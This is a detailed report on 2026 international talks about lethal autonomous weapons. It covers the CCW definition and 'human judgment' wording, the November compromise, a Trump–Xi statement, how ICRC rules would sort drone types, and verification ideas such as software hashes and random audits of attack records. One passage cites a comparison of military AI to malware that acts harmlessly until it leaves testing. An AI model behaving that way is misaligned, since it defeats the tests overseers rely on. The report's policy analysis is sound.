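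Ukraine would also gain from a treaty that Russia obeyed, because Russian drones attack its cities nearly every night. But Russia is one of the states most likely to prevent such a treaty.

### What the experts agreed in September

In 2023 the CCW's members told the expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The instrument could be a treaty or a voluntary code, and the members told the experts not to prejudge which. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, wrote a draft and revised it after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, said the draft was already good enough to start negotiations.

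The last session opened around 31 August 2026. The chair later told diplomats preparing the November conference that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations, 2026). None of the four countries blocked it. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreed definition as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

The definition prepared for the 2026 sessions covered, roughly, weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that some states worried about the word "identify". If a weapon had to perform all three steps to meet the definition, an army could argue that its drone was exempt because people had already identified the type of vehicle it should attack. The chair restored the word, which an earlier draft had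 left out, and added a subparagraph to try to address that worry.

He also removed a passage defining "lethal", so states could still argue about whether the word covers a weapon that attacks only objects. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, for example, was apparently searching for a propane tank.

Most of the duties in the draft were familiar. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) would forbid states to target civilians or civilian objects with an autonomous weapon, which the law of war forbids with any weapon. States would also agree not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, but they could keep a minimum number of these weapons for training and developing countermeasures.

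That second duty is narrower than it looks. A drone that can't tell a soldier from a farmer would be unlawful to use in a village, but an army could say the drone had a lawful use against ships on the open sea. The army could then build it without breaching the duty, but commanders would have to keep it out of villages. This is close to the American view that the law should govern how armies use a weapon, which may be one reason the text got through.

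Delegates at the last session also discussed legal reviews of new weapons. Mexico supported them as a way to identify in advance the conditions for using a weapon lawfully, according to the United Nations transcript. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already requires China and Ukraine to review new weapons, but the United States and India never ratified it. American forces review their weapons anyway as a matter of policy, but a binding rule would make it harder for a later administration to end the reviews.

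### "Control and human judgment"

The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allowed the amount of control to vary with the situation. States had argued about the phrase's meaning at the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will.

During the final session, the wording in one central paragraph became "control and human judgment". Because "human" now comes only before "judgment", the phrase might, out of context, allow one machine to control another. Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control, according to the United Nations transcript.

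Before the 2026 sessions, the chair also moved human judgement and control from the part of the draft about existing law to the part about duties specific to autonomous weapons. A natural reading is that this makes the requirement a new duty. Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2 drone, rejected that reading. According to the United Nations transcript, it stated for the record that the words set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control". It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

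So states agreed on the phrase "control and human judgment" without agreeing on what it requires. If a commander sends a drone to search 5 square kilometres for an hour and the radio link fails after ten minutes, supporters of strict rules could say that control ended when the link failed. A government that shared Türkiye's view could say that the commander exercised enough control by choosing the area, the time and the type of target.

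Journalists and campaigners judged the result differently. *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales, 2026) concluded that the UN had defined autonomous weapons but diluted the control over them. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), published in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21, went further and reported that language on human control and protection had dropped out altogether. That overstates the change, because the final report still refers to control and human judgment throughout, though in weaker terms than before. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report didn't reflect all the progress made but was enough to start negotiations.

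### The November review conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. A few days earlier, Travers (2026) had asked in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* whether the meeting would be another missed opportunity. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

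Around 100 countries wanted binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). That path would have ended in about 2031, when the next review conference is due if members keep to their usual schedule.

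The talks lasted until the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Under the compromise, experts have two years to develop rules, which could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). ABC News reported that states had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

| | Seven countries' proposal | American proposal | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step | Open negotiations | Work towards an agreement over five years | Develop rules over two years |
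| Would the rules bind? | Yes, for most supporters | No | Undecided |

The United States got a timetable longer than the treaty's supporters wanted but much shorter than it had proposed. It also failed to rule out a binding result, though it didn't need to because it can withhold its consent in 2028.

Russia seems to have been the firmer opponent. The News International reported that Russian opposition weakened the outcome, and advocacy groups blamed Russia for much of the obstruction over the years. News accounts of the conference don't name China, India or Ukraine as leading opponents. China and India may have been content with a compromise that didn't commit them to anything, and the consensus rule meant they didn't have to say so.

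Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the legal advocacy group Lex International, said states were putting the problem off for another two years. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

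Both views are reasonable. The experts used to be asked only to list what an instrument might contain, and now they must work out the instrument itself, which is real progress. But they still don't know whether they are drafting law or advice, and that affects every sentence they write. Governments accept strict wording more easily in a voluntary code than in a treaty. If the experts write for a treaty, they may weaken the text so that the United States and Russia will agree to it, and then find in 2028 that neither will accept even the weakened version as binding.

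Treaty supporters could still turn to the General Assembly. They number about 100 countries, which is a majority of its 193 members but short of the two-thirds they might need if the Assembly treated the matter as an "important question". The two-year extension makes this move less likely before 2028, because governments that prefer talks with the big powers can argue for giving the CCW one more chance.

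### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, two days before the Geneva deal. On 20 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He used the term "SI", short for super intelligence, which is the Trump administration's name for AI.

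Bessent described the agreement in two ways in the same sentence. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later referred to launching major military operations.

The broader promise would require a person to take part in every military decision, so an army couldn't use a drone that selects its own targets. That would go beyond the Pentagon's directive, which allows autonomous weapons after a senior review. The narrower promise would require a person to approve only the launch of a major operation, so a general could order an invasion and leave thousands of individual strikes to software. It would change almost nothing, because no government has proposed letting a machine decide whether to start a war.

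China's written account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It doesn't report an agreement on this or mention military decisions. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI.

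Voice of America pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but without a text, neither government can hold the other to a definition of "involved" or "major".

Xi's earlier understanding with Biden on military AI was firmer. In November 2024 they agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published a statement affirming "the need to maintain human control" over that decision, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). That commitment was also easier to make, because nuclear powers have strong reasons of their own to keep a person in control of these weapons. Both countries' armies expect to gain from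 letting software make more of the decisions in drone warfare, so an unwritten promise about drones is much less likely to hold.

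## Which of these programmes would the proposed rules forbid?

Of six common kinds of system, the Red Cross's proposed rules would clearly forbid only one, a drone that searches an area for soldiers and attacks them by itself. They would restrict a ship's automatic missile defence. They would neither forbid nor restrict a drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle a person has locked onto, a ground robot that a person fires by remote control, or software that only proposes targets. The same applies to an uncrewed fighter while a person orders each shot, but a software update could let it fire without that order.

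### How the rules sort weapons

The proposed rules cover only autonomous weapons. The ICRC's 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, which proposed treaty wording, counts a human action as intervention only if it materially affects the choice of target or the attack.

The prohibitions on unpredictable and anti-personnel weapons would cover development, production, stockpiling and transfer as well as use. A weapon counts as anti-personnel if its target profile represents people. A target profile is the general description that sensor data must match before the weapon attacks, such as the shape and heat of a tank.

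All other autonomous weapons would face restrictions. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) would let them attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. They could not attack a hotel, which may be a lawful target while troops are staying there but not after they leave. The paper would also allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This is stricter than the 2024 wording, under which armies were to avoid concentrations of civilians.

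The results below apply only to the Red Cross's version of the rules. The draft that the CCW's experts agreed on in September 2026 is much looser, and SIPRI notes that states still disagree about which autonomous weapons to forbid and which to restrict.

### Ship defences and locked drones

The rules would restrict a warship's automatic gun but usually allow its use, because it targets incoming missiles, which are military by nature, and covers a small area under a sailor's supervision. In a port or a crowded strait, using the gun could break the 2026 version of the rules because fishing boats and airliners may be nearby. Navies are unlikely to switch off their defences there, so negotiators would probably have to soften the rule. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the physicist Jürgen Altmann wants to ban nearly all other autonomous weapons but would exempt close-in defences like these.

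A drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle selected by a person is not an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's 2026 paper explicitly excludes "locking on" to a target that somebody has already defined, and the exclusion applies even if jamming cuts the radio link on the way. A design could still count as an autonomous weapon if its software lost the vehicle in smoke and attacked a similar one instead, because the software would have selected the second target. A manufacturer could avoid this by making the drone abort when it loses its lock.

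### Drones that search for soldiers

The proposed rules would forbid a drone that searches for soldiers, however accurate it is, because its target profile represents people. The ICRC argues that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender might look to the drone's sensors much like one about to shoulder a rifle and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. So a drone that never mistook a farmer for a soldier could still kill surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects.

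The ten drones that a Ukrainian manufacturer says destroyed everything they found near Bakhmut would be forbidden if their software treated people as targets.

If the same drone searched for tanks, the rules would restrict it but not forbid it. An army could use it on an empty plain but not over a village. It could not let the drone search for ordinary trucks because, as the ICRC points out, fleeing civilians may drive similar ones. The Russian drone that was apparently looking for a propane tank in Zaporizhzhia would also break the restrictions, since a propane tank is not military by nature. India's Harpy attacks radars that are military by nature, but its operators would still have to keep it away from civilians.

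The proposed rules might forbid a large swarm even if it attacked only tanks. The ICRC says that complex swarms can behave in ways that no commander could reasonably anticipate. It has a similar concern about machine learning, especially software that keeps changing after an attack begins. Most image detectors stop learning before engineers install them, so the rules would be more likely to allow them.

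### Uncrewed fighters and ground robots

The US Air Force says a person will make every decision to release a weapon from its uncrewed fighters. Jets used that way would fall outside the restrictions. But the 2024 wording covers weapons *designed* to attack without human intervention, so a jet with an autonomous mode might count as an autonomous weapon even if nobody used that mode. The ICRC suggests that a treaty could exempt such a jet from the restrictions while a person controls its attacks.

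The suggested exemption doesn't apply to the prohibitions, so a state could own a jet with an unused mode for attacking enemy fighters, but not one with an unused mode for attacking people. If the air force switched on the mode for attacking fighters, the restrictions would apply, and airliners in the area would be a problem.

The proposed rules would not cover a ground robot if its operator picks each target and fires, even if software drives it. They would forbid the robot if its makers added a sentry mode that shot anyone who approached after the radio link failed.

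Neither change would need new hardware. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) says lethal autonomy might be "just a setting" on a remotely operated weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* argues that the software, rather than the aircraft, determines whether anyone can show that such a system behaves predictably. The ICRC says states must review a weapon's legality again when a change affects how it selects or attacks targets. But each state reviews its own weapons, so its rivals may never learn of the change.

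### Software that proposes targets

The ICRC's 2026 paper leaves out decision-support systems, so the rules wouldn't apply to Maven or Delta as long as people decide what to attack. This is a large gap, because such software can influence thousands of strikes.

The requirement that human intervention materially affect an attack might narrow the gap. If officers approved every proposal within seconds, a lawyer could argue that their approval had no material effect, so the software and the weapons it directed together formed an autonomous weapon. The ICRC doesn't make this argument, and an army would answer that its officers could have refused.

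| System | Result under the Red Cross's rules | A change that would alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic missile defence | Restricted | Using it against people: forbidden |
| Drone locked onto a vehicle | Untouched | Picking a new tank after losing the lock: restricted |
| Drone searching for soldiers | Forbidden | Removing its autonomous mode so that a person must choose each target: untouched |
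| Uncrewed fighter, with a person ordering each shot | Untouched | Choosing enemy aircraft by itself: restricted |
| Remotely operated armed robot | Untouched | Adding a sentry mode that shoots people: forbidden |
| Software that proposes targets | Untouched | Ordering strikes with no real human decision: restricted or forbidden |

### How much of the investment would a ban reach?

A ban would not cover most of the spending described in earlier sections. About 83% of the Pentagon's 2027 request for AI and networks would go to computing infrastructure, Maven and a related network, and none of that money would buy weapons. Engineers could use the computers to develop a forbidden weapon, but the treaty would ban only the weapon.

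The Drone Dominance request is closer to what the rules cover, but only about 40% of it is for uncrewed systems and their software. The rest would pay for supply, training, personnel and defences against drones. The rules might restrict those defences but would not forbid them if they were predictable and fired only at drones. How much of the 40% a ban would cover depends on what the software lets each weapon do, which can't be determined from budget documents.

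Ukraine's target locks, India's air-defence network and China's target-recognition software are also outside the prohibitions as long as people choose what to attack. The software China has requested to recognise camouflaged personnel could fall under the prohibitions only if the PLA built it into a weapon that attacked by itself.

### The case for a treaty

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that international law fails to deal with software that selects targets because it governs human decisions. The ICRC, by contrast, says that under existing law a person always decides to launch the weapon and remains accountable for the attack. That answers the claim that nobody is responsible, but a prosecutor usually has to prove intent or knowledge, and a commander who trusted a faulty detector may have had neither. Specific limits would make some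 cases simpler. If a treaty capped searches at one hour, a commander who ordered a six-hour search would have broken it even if the detector had seemed reliable.

An autonomous weapon's errors could also spread much further than a soldier's mistakes. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, warned in 2016 that every copy of a weapon could share the same flaw. Engineers can correct every copy, but only after someone notices the flaw, which is difficult if the drones destroy themselves and send back no video. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the November conference that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

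Guterres and Spoljaric worry that the weapons will spread "beyond control", according to the United Nations record of their August appeal. The ICRC's proposed treaty would also bind armed groups fighting in member states. Preventing the weapons' spread is probably the weakest of the main arguments for a treaty. Kallenborn points out that building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built paintball turrets that fire by themselves. A treaty could make it harder for armed groups to get well-tested weapons from governments, but it couldn't stop them from building crude ones.

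The moral argument is that a machine should not decide who dies. The ICRC says that killing people through a machine process undermines the agency of the person using force and the dignity of the victim. Camosy's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026) argues that doing so goes against the principles of our civilisation. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons on 3 December.

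Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon's directive, argued in 2016 that the dignity argument may romanticise war, because armies have killed impersonally and on an industrial scale since at least the nineteenth century. The argument also fits poorly with the ICRC's rules, which would allow, with restrictions, drones that select tanks, even though such drones also kill the crews through a machine process. The legal argument better explains why the rules treat tanks and soldiers differently, because a tank's status as a target is much more stable than a soldier's.

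### The case against

Altmann supports a ban on autonomous weapons but says speed is probably the strongest military motive for them. Against an equally capable enemy, a few seconds of radio delay and human thought can mean losing the target or the drone. But he argues that two forces with such fast weapons could escalate a crisis before anyone intervened, leaving both countries less safe. The need for speed also justifies some weapons much better than others. A ship needs to react to a missile within seconds, but an army seldom has to react that fast to a soldier walking across a field.

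American diplomats expect autonomy to make weapons more accurate. The roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further and has argued that a robot could behave better than a soldier, because it doesn't need to protect itself and can hold fire when the situation is unclear. This would be an advantage if engineers built robots that way and their recognition software worked well in the field. But a target lock already provides much of the accuracy without letting software choose the target. Accuracy also doesn't help a weapon recognise surrender, which is a problem the ICRC has raised.

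Another objection is that rivals would cheat. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, opposed a global ban partly because it expected Russia and China to break their promises. At the November conference, Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). That makes it unlikely that Russia would accept inspectors. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel.

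The ICRC accepts that the mine ban has not eliminated landmines because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their rivals do, but it credits the ban with vastly reducing the number of victims.

### What could an inspector see?

The same 2021 commission said arms control for AI-enabled weapons was then "technically unverifiable", but recommended research into ways to verify it. The main difficulty is that a permitted drone and a forbidden one can be the same aircraft with different software. Altmann says a ban on all armed drones would be easier to check because inspectors can see bomb bays and gun mounts from outside. But about 40 countries already have armed drones and won't give them up soon.

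Inspectors could look for specialised AI chips. Kallenborn thinks the absence of such a chip would be strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomy, but Mittelsteadt (2021) warns in *AI Verification* that an ordinary processor may be enough to make a small drone autonomous. This warning seems right for the cheap drones that armies use most. Finding a chip would not prove much either, because a drone with a legal target lock may carry the same chip as a forbidden drone.

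Reading all of a weapon's software would reveal far more, but armies would refuse to hand it over, and inspectors might not understand it. Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors examine only the part that releases the weapon and trace the source of its orders. For example, a digital gate could accept target coordinates from AI but accept the order to fire only from the operator's console. An inspector could check the gate without seeing the rest of the drone's software.

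This would require armies to redesign many weapons. It would show that a person has to give the order, but not that the person looks at the target first. Drones built to withstand jamming are harder still to check, because they have to act on an order given before the link failed. The inspector would have to find out whether that order specified one vehicle or a whole area.

A state could also install different software as soon as the inspector left. Mittelsteadt proposes using a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. An inspector could keep the hash of the approved software and check a year later whether the drone's software still produces the same one.

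This would work well for a weapon that seldom changes, but Ukrainian designers revise their drones about every two weeks. Every legitimate update would change the hash too, so inspectors might have to review 26 versions of one drone in a year.

A test can confirm that a drone is able to select and attack a target by itself, but it can't rule this out. If the drone waits for an operator, its owner may have turned the autonomous mode off for the day. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* similarly compares military AI to malware that behaves harmlessly until it leaves the test environment.

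### Checking attacks afterwards

Since inspectors can't rule out a hidden mode in advance, Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud propose checking attacks after they happen. Their method works roughly like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw and did, including the commands and a video of the operator's hands. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. Computers calculate a hash of each record and store it with the time. The army keeps the records themselves.
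3. An international organisation collects the hashes, which reveal nothing about the fighting.
4. Months later, the organisation asks for the full records of some attacks, chosen at random or because they look suspicious. It recalculates the hashes to make sure that nobody has altered the records.

The organisation wouldn't need to check many attacks. If a share *p* of the recorded attacks broke the rules and inspectors checked *n* at random, their chance of finding at least one violation would be about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Sixty checks would give a 95% chance if 5% of attacks broke the rules, and a 45% chance if 1% did. The total number of attacks hardly affects this chance, which is useful in a war where Ukraine confirmed more than 200,000 hits in one month.

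But an army could choose not to record its illegal attacks, or film an operator pressing a button after software had already chosen the target. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating. Honest armies can also lose records to jamming, because a drone that loses its link and then destroys itself can't transmit its last ones.

The method was also designed for a broader ban than the one the Red Cross proposes. Altmann wants a person to control every attack except those by close-in defences, so any other attack without an operator would be a violation. The Red Cross would allow some attacks without an operator, so inspectors would also need records of the target type, the area and the time limit.

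Wreckage could reveal some unrecorded attacks. Kallenborn lists flight logs, video, chips and missing radio receivers as possible evidence. Ukrainian investigators used computers from Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia in a similar way. Very fast reactions or hundreds of drones adapting together would also suggest autonomy, although drones on preset routes can look coordinated. Sophisticated drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

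### What past treaties suggest

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed only about how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow each year, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). They settled that summer for a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but still allowed underground tests. States that don't trust each other may similarly find it easier to ban visible uses of autonomous weapons than hidden software.

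Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked the vehicles that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). The banned SS-20 looked very similar to the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI gives off no comparable signal. Inspectors at a drone factory's gate would learn little, since the army could install the forbidden software later.

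Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluding that preparation could make AI agreements about as manageable to verify as nuclear ones. But he focuses on AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, while a small drone needs only one cheap chip.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two countries, the parties mostly inspected each other, while treaties with many members relied much more on international inspectors, whose findings are harder to dismiss as political. They also found that states tend not to demand a special inspection when the suspected country has a powerful protector, so they propose that unusual data trigger inspections of AI automatically. Random checks of attack records would also avoid the need for any government to make an accusation.

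In its 2024 submission, the ICRC argues that states shouldn't delay the rules until they agree on verification, and notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. But the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after joining that convention, which shows the danger of a ban without verification. The ICRC's better example is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before armies had used them. But armies gave up much less under that ban than they would by renouncing autonomous drones.

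Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, thought verification was good enough if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time to deny the cheater its benefit. By that standard, a ban on drones that hunt soldiers might be workable even if inspections missed some, because a few secret drones wouldn't decide a war and thousands would leave wreckage and witnesses. ICRAC (2018), a group of academics who campaign against autonomous weapons, argued that states would struggle to hide large programmes. Limits on uncrewed fighters would be much harder to enforce, because an air force could keep the autonomous mode switched off for years and gain the most from it on the first day of a war.
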